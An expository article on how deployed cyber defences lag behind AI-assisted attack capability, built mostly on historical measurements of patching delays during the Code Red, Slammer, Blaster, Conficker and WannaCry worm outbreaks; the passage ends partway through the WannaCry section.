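# How far deployed cyber defences lag behind AI attack capability

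## What the gap is and how it is measured

One of the main ways to break into a computer is to exploit a mistake in its software. When the software's maker learns of the mistake, it can publish a correction, but this protects only the machines on which it is installed. Attackers have long taken advantage of the delay between publication and installation. From 2001 to 2003, Code Red, Slammer and Blaster spread across the internet through mistakes that the maker had already corrected. All three were worms, programs that spread from machine to machine without a person's help. By 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems could find mistakes in software, and turn published ones into working attacks, within hours, while many organisations still took weeks or months to install a correction. The same systems can help defenders find and correct mistakes first, so it is not obvious whether AI widens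 or narrows the gap between attack and defence. Part of the difficulty is that public debate tends to conflate three separate things: how well AI systems perform in tests, what attacks actually occur, and how well ordinary machines are protected.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as running commands on a stranger's machine. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw, and a patch is a software update that removes the flaw.

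*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced several flaws over their lifetimes, using break-ins that victims had reported to the CERT Coordination Center, an American security incident centre. One flaw was in phf, a small phone-directory program that came with two popular web servers. Jennifer Myers discovered it and posted the details to a mailing list on 5 February 1996. Over the next few weeks, IBM and two emergency response teams published advice on how to fix it. In June, somebody released a script that let people with little skill exploit the flaw. Reported break-ins did not rise steeply until August, six months after the fix became available, and they continued until November 1998.

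For nearly all of that time, a fix existed but the victims had not applied it. The other flaws in the study had similar histories. These were the most heavily reported flaws in CERT's files, and many victims never report anything, so the cases cannot show what happens with a typical flaw. They do show that a flaw can remain dangerous for years after a patch is published.

Disclosure has become more orderly since then. The finder of a flaw often tells the maker privately, and the maker announces the flaw and the patch together. CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gives each flaw its own number so that everyone can refer to the same one. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) estimates that about 80% of flaws have a patch on the day of disclosure. It also recounts the case of Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used piece of Apache software. A researcher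 told Apache about the flaw on 24 November 2021, and Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December. Four months after the announcement, many systems on the internet were still vulnerable.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists; the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to fix it. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch available, so attackers depend on finding machines that have not been updated. Definitions vary. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says a zero-day becomes an n-day when the maker issues a fix. The research institute RAND calls any flaw without a public patch a zero-day, whether or not anyone exploits it. *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0* (Kandek, 2009) uses the term for flaws whose exploits are already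 circulating when the flaw becomes public. Two counts of zero-days may therefore differ and both be correct. The patch is the more useful dividing line for judging defences, because defenders cannot install an update before it exists, however diligent they are.

The stages do not always come in the same order. The life cycle in Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* includes a stage of private exploitation, in which the discoverer and perhaps a few associates use a flaw before anyone publishes it. AI may be putting the stages out of order more often. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays the account of a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from little more than a rough idea of what the flaw concerned, well before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but if it generalises, the weeks between a private report and a public announcement, on which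 the defenders' head start depends, are less safe than they were for Log4Shell.

### Capability, use and posture

Frontier capability is the most that any existing AI system can do in attack, as shown in tests. Field use is what observers see attackers do. Deployed posture means the defences in place on working systems, which can be far worse than the best on the market.

Capability, field use and posture each have their own statistics. For capability, the first key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives results from a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which AI found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. By late 2026 that result is old. For field use, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports the security firm VulnCheck's finding that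 only 1% of vulnerabilities discovered by AI had been exploited in the wild. For posture, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. These figures are compatible, but none of them can be worked out from the other two.

There are two gaps. The frontier-to-field gap is the difference between what AI systems can do in a laboratory and what attackers have taken up. The field-to-posture gap is the difference between what attackers routinely do and what ordinary machines can withstand. The two can move in opposite directions. If criminals adopted last year's AI tools tomorrow, the frontier-to-field gap would shrink and the field-to-posture gap would grow, even with no new models and no change in defences.

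The frontier-to-field gap is hard to observe because attackers hide. Researchers rely on lists of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), such as those kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and by VulnCheck. An entry is good evidence that somebody exploited the flaw, but a missing entry is only weak evidence that nobody did. Trends are also hard to interpret, because a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Attacks can also become dangerous before they reach the frontier. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that a campaign against print-management servers in late summer 2026 ran on a cheap, openly downloadable model.

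On the defensive side, "the defender" is an average over very different organisations. A large technology company may use AI to search its own code for flaws before release. Murphy and Stone contrast such firms with "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. The NCSC expects the same split, between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. A better defensive tool narrows the field-to-posture gap only in organisations that use it.

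Evidence about one gap is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes trials in which AI agents attacked and defended under the same rules. When a successful defence also had to keep the service available, the difference between attackers' and defenders' success was not statistically significant. This result counts against the claim that AI is inherently better at attack, though it does not show that attackers and defenders are equally capable. It has little bearing on a hospital that must test an update before relying on it in patient care, and the paper notes that long real-world patch timelines do not map directly onto the contest. Slow patching in hospitals is likewise no evidence about which of two AI agents would win.

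### The exposed share

For a single flaw, the exposed share, S(t), measures the part of the field-to-posture gap that depends on patching. It is the fraction of affected systems still unpatched t days after the patch came out. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, take the idea from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. If T is the number of days after the patch's release at which a vulnerable machine receives it, then S(t) = Pr[T > t], the probability that the machine is still unpatched at time t. The patch half-life, h, is the time until half of the affected systems have the patch, so S(h) = 0.5.

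When researchers estimate S(t) from real machines, observation often ends before a machine is patched, a problem statisticians call censoring. For example, a laptop's owner may remove the monitoring software while the laptop is still unpatched. Counting the laptop as patched would overstate how quickly defenders patch, and counting it as unpatched forever would understate it. Nappa and colleagues use a standard estimator that counts such a machine as unpatched until its last sighting and excludes it afterwards.

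The half-life describes only the defenders. The corresponding measure for attackers is the time-to-exploit, the number of days from disclosure or patch release to the first known exploitation. Sources differ on which start date they use, and the choice can matter a good deal. Both measures affect the share of machines still exposed on the day the attack begins, which is what matters for safety. In the desktop programs that Nappa and colleagues studied, the median share of machines with the patch was at most 14% when exploits appeared, so the median exposed share was at least 86%.

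A simple formula makes the relation visible. Suppose that each day the same proportion of the remaining systems receives the patch. Then

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

In an invented example, one flaw affects two populations of machines. The unpatched machines have a half-life of 30 days in one population and 15 days in the other. The attack comes either 26 days after the patch, as the Blaster worm did after Microsoft's, or 5 days after it.

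| Patch half-life (invented) | Still unpatched on day 5 | Still unpatched on day 26 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 89% | 55% |
| 15 days | 79% | 30% |

Patching twice as fast protects another quarter of all machines from the later attack, but only another tenth from the earlier one. This is because halving the half-life squares the exposed share, and squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it. Since the exposed share depends only on the ratio t/h, defenders who face an attack on day 5 instead of day 26 must shorten their half-life in the same proportion, from 30 days to just under six, to keep the exposed share at 55%.

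The calculation does not apply to a zero-day attack until a patch is released, because every affected system is unpatched until then, whatever the half-life h. After the release, a short half-life limits how long attackers can continue.

Real patching follows this curve for a few weeks and then falls behind it. Kandek, using scans by the security firm Qualys, found a half-life of 29.5 days for critical flaws in 2008. At that rate, less than 1% of systems should have remained unpatched after seven months, but the share levelled off at 5 to 10%. More recent figures from Qualys, which sells patching tools, show the same pattern, with 33% of vulnerable systems still unpatched after 21 days and 12% after 90. An exponential curve through the first point would leave about 1% at 90 days. A half-life therefore understates how many systems stay unpatched for months, and these may be enough for an attacker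 who can search the whole internet.

Lohn and Jackson fit curves to historical delays in exploit-writing and patching to estimate the probability that a machine is unpatched while attackers have a working exploit. In their models, for flaws that become public before a patch exists, instant exploit-writing would leave 60% more systems exposed at day 100 than the baseline. If patches were also written instantly, the number would still be 30% above the baseline. Installation is the slow part, because administrators hesitate to install a patch that might break something, and an AI system that writes patches faster does not by itself remove that worry. Lohn and Jackson call their models highly uncertain, and the delays behind them predate 2022, so the ordering of the effects is more reliable than the percentages.

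### What patching figures leave out

Counting missing patches can overstate or understate how easy a machine is to attack. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US standards agency NIST, treats patching as one of several responses to a flaw. An organisation can also switch off the vulnerable feature, put the machine behind a firewall, separate it from the rest of the network or retire it. Some of these measures leave the flaw in place, so a survey of software versions would still count the machine as exposed.

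Unsupported equipment distorts the figures further, because its maker no longer issues patches for new flaws. An old industrial controller without support stays in the exposed share permanently, even if its owner has cut it off from every outside network. The count can also be too low. Souppaya and Scarfone warn that organisations which scan only once a month, or scan without logging in to the machines, will tend to find fewer flaws than they have. They also consider totals inadequate, because the risk from leaving 10% of machines unpatched depends on how important those machines are to the organisation and how serious the missing patches are.

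Many intrusions don't require a software flaw. An attacker with a stolen password can log in to an up-to-date system, so login security is as much a part of deployed posture as patching is. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

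Patch data also omit monitoring, so they don't show what happens after a break-in. Arbaugh and colleagues distinguish systems that are hardened, vulnerable and compromised. A patch turns a vulnerable system into a hardened one, but on a compromised system it may only fix the flaw without removing the intruder. The machine is still no longer counted in the share of systems that are exposed.

These omissions matter a great deal when the attacker is a patient intruder who can choose between a stolen password, a deceptive email and an old server, but much less when it is a worm that needs no password or click, only a reachable machine that still has the flaw.

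## Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, 2001 to 2003

A worm outbreak tests the defences of much of the internet within hours or days. Researchers could count the infected machines remotely, and for two flaws from this period they also checked day after day who had installed the patch.

### Code Red

Code Red attacked IIS, Microsoft's web server software. On 18 June 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced the flaw, released a patch and urged administrators to install it immediately. The first version of the worm appeared 24 days later, on 12 July, and spread slowly. A second version began spreading on 19 July, 31 days after the patch, and infected 359,104 machines in less than 14 hours.

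The count comes from *Code-Red* (2002), by Moore, Shannon and Brown of CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. They date the patch to 26 June, which would cut the warning to 23 days. But Microsoft's bulletin is dated 18 June, and a mailing-list thread, *IIS Security Tip, was FW* (2001), supports that date. It reproduces the notice Microsoft emailed that afternoon and a comment from Ryan Finley, the president of SurveyMonkey, who had just applied the fix.

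Moore and colleagues counted infections by monitoring blocks of unused internet addresses, the largest of which made up 1/256 of all addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so a computer that does so is either misconfigured or looking for victims. They counted a computer as infected once it had contacted two such addresses. The total is a lower bound because the monitors could not detect some infected machines inside private networks.

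Over longer periods, the method instead overcounts infected machines. Between 2 and 16 August the monitors picked up two million infected addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses, so a single infected machine can look like a dozen. Moore and colleagues advise against using addresses to count machines over more than 24 hours.

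Infected machines became active at about eight in the morning, local time, and went quiet in the afternoon and evening. Working web servers run all night, so many of the victims were probably office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Microsoft had addressed its bulletin to "system administrators of web servers", and these users would not have realised that it applied to them even if they had read it.

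The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, and analysts knew that it would start again on 1 August. Owners therefore had twelve days' notice of a second outbreak, as well as national news coverage. Each day from 24 July, CAIDA checked a new random sample of 10,000 machines infected on 19 July for the patch. Up to 31 July, the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5% a day. On NANOG (2001), a mailing list for network operators, CAIDA's k claffy wrote that patching was "as slow as we feared" and predicted 100,000 to 300,000 infected machines within hours of the restart. By the end of 1 August, CAIDA had seen about 275,000 infected addresses, only 23% fewer than in the first outbreak.

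Patching sped up only after the worm returned, when the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. On 14 August, 66% of the British machines in the survey and 60% of the American ones had the patch, compared with 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues attribute these differences partly to poor communication of warnings outside English-speaking countries.

The survey covered only machines that still lacked the patch on 19 July, so these percentages leave out owners who had installed it in June. The infection count also cannot be used to calculate the share of IIS machines that were exposed, because CAIDA did not measure how many were already safe.

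### Patching before and after a worm

A researcher who wants to see how owners behave from the first day has to choose the machines before the attack. Eric Rescorla, an independent security consultant, did this in the summer of 2002 with a flaw in OpenSSL, a free program library that web servers use for encrypted connections. The OpenSSL team announced the flaw on 30 July and released patches within minutes. *Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) reports twice-daily tests of 891 web servers that used the library. Their owners should have been better than average at patching, because they had chosen to run security software and most used Unix systems, whose administrators had a reputation for experience.

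After a week, 23% of the servers were safe (Rescorla also gives 20%), and after two weeks still fewer than a third. Rescorla fitted a curve to the first four weeks. If V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days, then

V(t) = 60 + 36e^(−0.11t).

The second term represents owners who were going to install the fix without further prompting. Half of them had done so after ln 2 / 0.11 days, or a little over six days. The 60 represents everyone else. As in Kandek's data, the curve falls exponentially to a floor, but this floor is far higher. The whole group did not yet have a patch half-life, because the exposed share was levelling off above 50%.

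On 13 September, 45 days after the announcement, a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw. Almost 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. A second wave of patching reduced this to about 33%, where it levelled off. In November Rescorla told Lemos (2002), in *Security holes aren't being filled*, that three in ten were still vulnerable. So roughly 40% of owners patched after the news of the flaw, a little over a quarter waited for an attack, and the rest did not patch. The network operator Sean Donelan describes a similar "40/40 rule" in *Re* (Donelan, 2004), by which about 40% of the vulnerable population patches before an exploit appears and about 40% afterwards. This is a rule of thumb based on his own experience, and Rescorla's second wave was smaller than it predicts.

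Patching depended heavily on who ran the server. After 27 days, 71% of servers in the smallest hosting groups, those with one to four machines in the sample, were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, a large hosting company. Verio upgraded its machines in bulk, and the share of vulnerable servers in the whole sample dropped visibly when it did. Owners' past updating habits also predicted whether they patched. Those running the latest version of OpenSSL when the flaw was announced fixed about 70% of their servers within four weeks, while those running the oldest versions fixed none.

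Rescorla suspects that some owners delayed deliberately, which was not obviously foolish. The first OpenSSL fix made it easy for an outsider to crash the server, and the team had to issue two more versions within ten days. An owner who waits for an exploit lets other people find such mistakes, and loses little if there is time to act once the attack begins. Ignorance of the alternatives also played a part. Owners could have blocked the attack by switching off an obsolete feature in a configuration file, but more than 90% of the software suppliers' notices left out the information that would have led them to it. At any one time, no more than ten of the 891 servers had the feature switched off.

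### Slammer

Four months after Slapper, the Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, left defenders no time to act. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database program and MSDE, a smaller edition that software makers built into their own products. *Microsoft Security Bulletin MS02-039*, which a moderator forwarded to the Bugtraq mailing list (Ahmad, 2002), is dated 24 July 2002. It rates the flaw Slammer exploited as critical and points to the patch. The outbreak began 185 days later, shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003.

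The incident centre CERT/CC (2002) records that Microsoft had known of the flaw since 31 May, so the patch took 54 days. Panko (2003), in *Slammer*, dates the report to Microsoft to 17 July, which would mean the patch took a week. In either case, the delay after the patch was longer than the delay before it.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues, in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured the outbreak from traffic to unused addresses, as CAIDA had done for Code Red. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. The monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour but could not see all of them, so 75,000 is a minimum. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or less than two and a half minutes at Slammer's initial pace. Slammer took longer because its own traffic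 clogged the networks it was using, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The 90% is a share of the unpatched machines that were open to attack, not of all machines running SQL Server. Customers had bought more than a million copies of the program, according to Panko, and nobody knows how many were patched, switched off or behind a firewall that night.

Slammer appeared at half past midnight New York time, but administrators still reacted well. Within an hour many sites were blocking its traffic, which was easy to recognise and to block without cutting off much else. This relieved the networks but saved hardly any machines, because nearly all the vulnerable ones were already infected. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a journal version of the study by the same six researchers, concludes that the worm's speed ruled out "any human-based response".

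Patching could have done little once the outbreak had started. If the number of unpatched machines was halving every 30 days, owners would have patched about 12 of 75,000 exposed machines in ten minutes. At a hundred times that rate, they would have patched about 1,200. The outcome depended on the software already in place at 05:30, and owners who had been waiting for an exploit before patching learned of it only when a server was infected.

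Slammer overloaded networks and made databases stop responding, but it destroyed no files. Panko collected reports that most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines were unavailable, that most broadband customers in South Korea lost their connections, and that emergency dispatchers for at least 14 fire departments near Seattle went back to paper. Moore and colleagues point out that people noticed the worm mainly because it kept transmitting. If it had stopped after ten minutes, investigators might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and 75,000 machines would still have been compromised.

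Panko gives several reasons why so many owners had not installed a critical patch in six months. The July patch took a lot of manual work, and owners had to install an earlier collection of updates first. In October Microsoft released another patch for the same program, which removed the July patch's protection unless the administrator chose a particular option. A simpler package came out on 17 January 2003, eight days before the worm, when many firms would still have been testing it. Before then, owners could also have installed the cumulative patch that Microsoft (2002) published on 2 October, which protected against Slammer too.

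Owners often did not know that they had MSDE, Microsoft's desktop version of SQL Server, because it had been installed as part of another product. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston patched all of its servers in July 2002 but still suffered heavy congestion from infected desktop computers. Russ Cooper of the security firm TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on the company's network were vulnerable. If the number of vulnerable computers had halved every 30 days, only 1.4% would have remained vulnerable after 185 days. One company's figure is weak evidence about others, but it shows how inaccurate a patching record can be when it covers only the programs on a list that is incomplete.

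Panko holds administrators partly responsible. Some had patched every server within 72 hours, and Panko considers it professionally unacceptable to have left an important database open for half a year. Bruce Schneier, whose company sold network monitoring, argued that no organisation could keep up with about 20 new patches a week, and that a defence that depended on patching was fragile. Microsoft's own record is the best evidence for Schneier's argument. The networks with the most simultaneous Code Red infections had belonged to Microsoft. After Slammer, a company spokesman, Rick Miller, confirmed to the *New York Times*, in a report relayed on NANOG (2003), that a number of its machines had gone unpatched. Microsoft knew about both patches and had good reason to install them, so carelessness among customers cannot be the whole explanation.

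### Blaster and the life of a worm

Blaster infected ordinary computers, not just servers, through a flaw in a service that ran by default on Windows 2000, Windows XP and some other versions of Windows. Microsoft (2003) released the patch on 16 July 2003. A working exploit was public ten days later, and the worm appeared on 11 August, 26 days after the patch.

The outbreak is the standard example of a worm's four-phase life cycle. The latency phase runs from the discovery of the flaw to the appearance of the worm. In the growth phase, the worm spreads through the exposed machines. In the decay phase, owners patch infected machines or take them off the network, and operators block the worm's traffic. In the persistence phase, a smaller infected population remains.

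Traffic to a block of about 16 million unused addresses showed all four phases. During latency, the number of computers probing the flawed service each day rose from 4–10 to 100–300, so attackers were showing an interest weeks before the worm existed. During growth, the number of infected addresses at first doubled about every nine minutes, and it peaked at nearly 15,000 in an hour. The hourly count began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, and for about four days it halved roughly every 12 hours. This decline doesn't measure patching alone, because an infected computer also disappears from the count when somebody turns it off or a provider blocks its traffic.

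The count then levelled off. Over two months from August 2004, a year after the outbreak, more than 200,000 addresses were still sending Blaster's traffic. A computer that changed address could be counted more than once, but the traffic came from about 90,000 small networks even when address changes within each network were ignored. Daily peaks were much lower, at 4,100 addresses, but many infected machines were online for only part of the day.

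Most of these computers were newly infected. Of the small networks infected in 2004, 73% had shown no infection during the outbreak. As owners cleaned or retired the first infected machines, the worm infected others. A computer set up from an old installation disc, for example, starts without any later patches. The exposed share S(t) follows a fixed group of machines from the day of the patch, so it misses those added later. A flaw can therefore stay dangerous even if everyone who owned an affected machine on that day eventually installs the update.

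Estimates of how many computers Blaster infected differ enormously. Monitors on unused addresses recorded at most 106,000 infected addresses in a day, and a project that pooled firewall records from tens of thousands of sites recorded 208,000. Microsoft, however, reported that a removal tool it released in January 2004 had helped to clean eight million computers that month. The tool made little difference to the traffic that the monitors recorded. Neither the monitors nor the firewalls detected infection attempts from nearly 95% of the networks on the internet, and it is unknown whether those networks were clean or were blocking outgoing traffic. The commonly quoted figure of 100,000 infections is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the true number may be much higher.

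### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft had begun to change how it wrote software before Slammer and Blaster appeared. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then its chairman, told employees in a memo to put security ahead of new features. Soon afterwards the company halted Windows development for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched existing code for flaws.

The halt could not help customers who were already running SQL Server 2000. It also missed a flaw in a new product. Windows Server 2003 went on sale in April 2003, after the review, and Microsoft's July bulletin lists it among the systems with the flaw that Blaster exploited. Searching code before release leaves owners fewer flaws to patch, but a worm can spread through a single flaw that the search misses.

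The second change concerned machines that still had flaws. Windows XP already included a firewall, a program that blocks unrequested connections. Microsoft noted in the Blaster bulletin that the firewall's default settings blocked the relevant traffic from the internet, but owners had to switch the firewall on, and many never had. Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004, turned it on for them and included the patch for the Blaster flaw.

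Unlike a patch, a default firewall does not require knowledge of the particular flaw, so it can stop a worm that exploits one nobody has reported yet. It also protects people who never read security bulletins. Moore and colleagues had called for something of this kind after Code Red. They concluded that patching alone would not contain worms, and they questioned the practice of switching on server software without telling the user. With the firewall on by default, the exposed share became a poorer guide to the danger worms posed to home computers.

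The protection had gaps. Windows 2000 had no such firewall, and Service Pack 2 was itself an update that somebody had to install. A public web server has to accept connections from strangers, and a firewall that allowed those connections would also have let Code Red in. Microsoft acknowledged in the Blaster bulletin that the connections a firewall would normally block from the internet were normally open between computers inside an organisation's network.

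## Conficker and WannaCry, 2008 to 2017

By 2008, Windows could download and install patches without the owner having to read a bulletin. If Code Red and Blaster had infected so many computers mainly because owners were inattentive, automatic updates should have removed much of the problem. The spread of two worms, Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017, shows how well this worked.

### An emergency patch

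On 23 October 2008, Microsoft patched a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers across a network. Microsoft (2008) warned that an attacker could use the flaw to build a worm. The company usually released patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it released this one early because attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

*MS08-067*, a set of slides by Mador, Childs and Misner, who worked on the response, reports that 409 million systems installed the patch in the first week, compared with 36 million for Blaster. Far more computers ran Windows by 2008, so this elevenfold increase does not mean that the exposed share fell by the same factor. The slides also give undated installation rates of 61% worldwide, about 72% in Japan and 35% in Greater China. They attribute the Chinese figure to the poor reception of a Microsoft programme against unlicensed copies of Windows,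 which had begun a few days earlier; some owners apparently refused the patch because they distrusted Microsoft.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites a Qualys estimate that 30% of Windows computers were still unpatched in January 2009. Kandek found a half-life of 29.5 days for critical flaws in 2008, which would have left only about 14% unpatched by mid-January. If half a billion computers were running Windows at the time, 30% would be 150 million machines, and even 14% would have left a worm with plenty of targets.

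Exploit code was public within four days of the patch, as Microsoft (2008) confirmed in an advisory on 27 October, but no worm was using it yet. The first version of Conficker appeared on 21 November, 29 days after the patch. Batchelder, Bawany and colleagues (2012) report in *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report, Volume 12* that it spread poorly, mainly because so many owners had already installed the update. Most of them worked for Microsoft and had some reason to credit its patch. The Rendon Group describes rapid spread inside companies that were slow to patch. Both accounts may be right, since a worm can fail to spread across most of the internet and still spread quickly through an unpatched office network.

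A second version, which appeared on 29 December, could also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks, so patched computers were no longer safe. In three weeks of reports from Microsoft's security software in 2011, more than two years after the patch, Batchelder and colleagues found that 60% of Conficker incidents involved passwords and 20% involved the flaw. Among computers running Windows XP, 51% of the attempts that the software blocked on home computers used the flaw, compared with 12% on workplace computers.

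Microsoft (2012) told the press that weak or stolen passwords had caused 92% of Conficker infections in organisations. But the workplace figures in its report count blocked attempts, which show how Conficker tried to spread, not how often each method succeeded. They also cover only computers that ran Microsoft's security software and whose owners had agreed to share data. Computers without security software were probably the least likely to have the patch, so the flaw it fixed may have mattered more than these figures suggest.

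Automatic updates also could not help anyone before the patch was released on 23 October. Mador and colleagues date the first attacks to 17 August, 67 days earlier, although elsewhere in their slides they put the first known exploit only 11 days before the patch. The early attacks were few and targeted, in Malaysia, Japan, the Philippines, Vietnam and Singapore. The flaw was a zero-day when these victims were attacked, but it was already an n-day for nearly everyone Conficker infected.

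Estimates of the number of infected computers vary widely. The Rendon Group estimates that 5 to 13 million were infected one year after the outbreak, based on about six million internet addresses. Batchelder and colleagues cite a peak of seven million, and an employee of the security firm F-Secure gave a figure of 15 million. SRI International, a research institute that analysed the worm, thought the numbers in the press were probably too high. Microsoft's figure of 220 million counts detections over two and a half years, so one computer can appear in it many times.

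### The Conficker Working Group

Computers infected with Conficker looked for instructions at a list of internet domains that changed every day. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block those domains before the worm's author could use them. The list at first contained 250 domains a day. The group then had less than three weeks to prepare for a new version that, from 1 April, generated 50,000 a day across the national domains of more than 100 countries.

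The blocking mostly worked, but mistakes in March let the author update nearly a million machines. In April some of these began to display advertisements for fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. Nobody used Conficker for the attacks on essential services that some experts had feared.

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, who regarded keeping Conficker's author from controlling the infected machines as their greatest success and not cleaning those machines as their greatest failure. Because the members were judging their own work and also reviewed the draft, their admission of failure is more credible than their claim of success. The author's intentions also remain unknown. Some analysts thought publicity had scared the author off, and a few thought the author had never planned a large attack.

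The cleanup failed partly because Conficker switched off automatic updates on infected computers and blocked access to security companies' websites, so Microsoft could no longer reach the machines that most needed its help. Members of the group recommended working more closely with internet providers, who can identify customers with infected computers and phone or write to them. Several countries were already setting up national programmes to do this.

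### Six years of cleaning up

Defenders directed the blocked domains to their own servers, known as sinkholes, which logged every infected computer that made contact. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries. Conficker's author had lost control of it early and then abandoned it, so the later fall in infections reflects what owners and defenders did, with little interference from an attacker.

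The logs list addresses rather than computers, the same problem as with Code Red, and hold 223 million addresses for 2009 alone. A Dutch subscriber might keep one address for months, while a German subscriber typically received a new one every day, so a weekly count would have made Germany look far worse than it was. Asghari and colleagues instead divided the average number of addresses seen per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. An hourly count misses computers that are switched off, but this does not distort the rate of decline as long as the missing fraction stays about the same. They excluded India and Malaysia because the measurement problems there were too severe.

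For each country they fitted an S-shaped growth curve up to the peak and an exponential decline after it. If H is the height of the peak and t is the number of weeks since then, the number of infected machines in the decline is

B(t) = He^(−γt),

where γ is the weekly decay rate. The median country had a γ of 0.009, so infections fell by 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37%, a year. This corresponds to a half-life of ln 2 / 0.009 = 77 weeks, or about a year and a half. In the slowest countries infections fell by about 23% a year, a half-life of more than two and a half years. In the fastest they fell by more than 50% a year, and Belarus had the highest rate of all.

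These half-lives describe computers that Conficker had already infected, rather than the rate of patching. The owners of these computers had mostly left them without the patch, a good password or working security software. That is why a half-life of 77 weeks is compatible with Kandek's 29.5 days, which also covers diligent owners. Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries, two years after the patch. Asghari and colleagues think the worm had by then run out of vulnerable machines to infect.

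By late 2011, six of the countries had national programmes to help people clean their computers: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A typical programme collected reports of infections, passed them to internet providers and offered owners removal tools or a telephone helpline. Infections did not fall visibly faster in these countries. A test comparing their rates of decline with those elsewhere gave p = 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time.

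With so few programmes, the test could easily miss a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre, which opened in 2010, also told the researchers that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier. But some obvious explanations do not fit the evidence. Most infected machines in these countries were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the programmes were designed to reach, and participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed on the Conficker data. The providers may have ignored the data because nobody controlled the worm any longer.

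If so, they misjudged the risk. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those for GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous network of infected computers, and found that 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses appeared in both. The overlap was 6% when they matched addresses day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses. An old, harmless infection was thus a sign that a computer was vulnerable to new ones. Two North American providers that did contact their customers reported that some ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

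Finland's authorities and main providers had already been notifying owners since 2005, and the country's infection rates stayed low for years. One small, wealthy country is weak evidence, but it suggests that a permanent system may achieve more than a campaign that begins after an outbreak.

Differences in wealth and software licensing explained more. Once the researchers adjusted for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows, a country's level of digital development and its rate of unlicensed software use together explained 78% of the variation in the height of the peak. Other things being equal, countries with high rates of unlicensed use had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. People with unlicensed copies often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable their software, although Microsoft said it supplied security patches to them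 too.

Asghari and colleagues use this comparison to argue for installing security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not. The argument is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because countries with more unlicensed software also differ in many other ways. The comparison also covers only how many computers caught the worm, not how quickly owners removed it. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and its successor Vista did, so owners of infected machines took longer than average even to replace them. Nearly a million computers still had the worm six years after the patch.

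### WannaCry

Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), dated 14 March, fixed another flaw in Windows file sharing. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for the flaw. WannaCry, a worm carrying ransomware, struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Ransomware is software that locks a computer's files and demands payment for their release. That evening, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in WannaCry that stopped it from locking more machines.

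WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament, examined the effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked devices in 34 of them. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five hospitals diverted ambulances. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,000. Trusts reported no harm to patients, but at least 139 people with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled.

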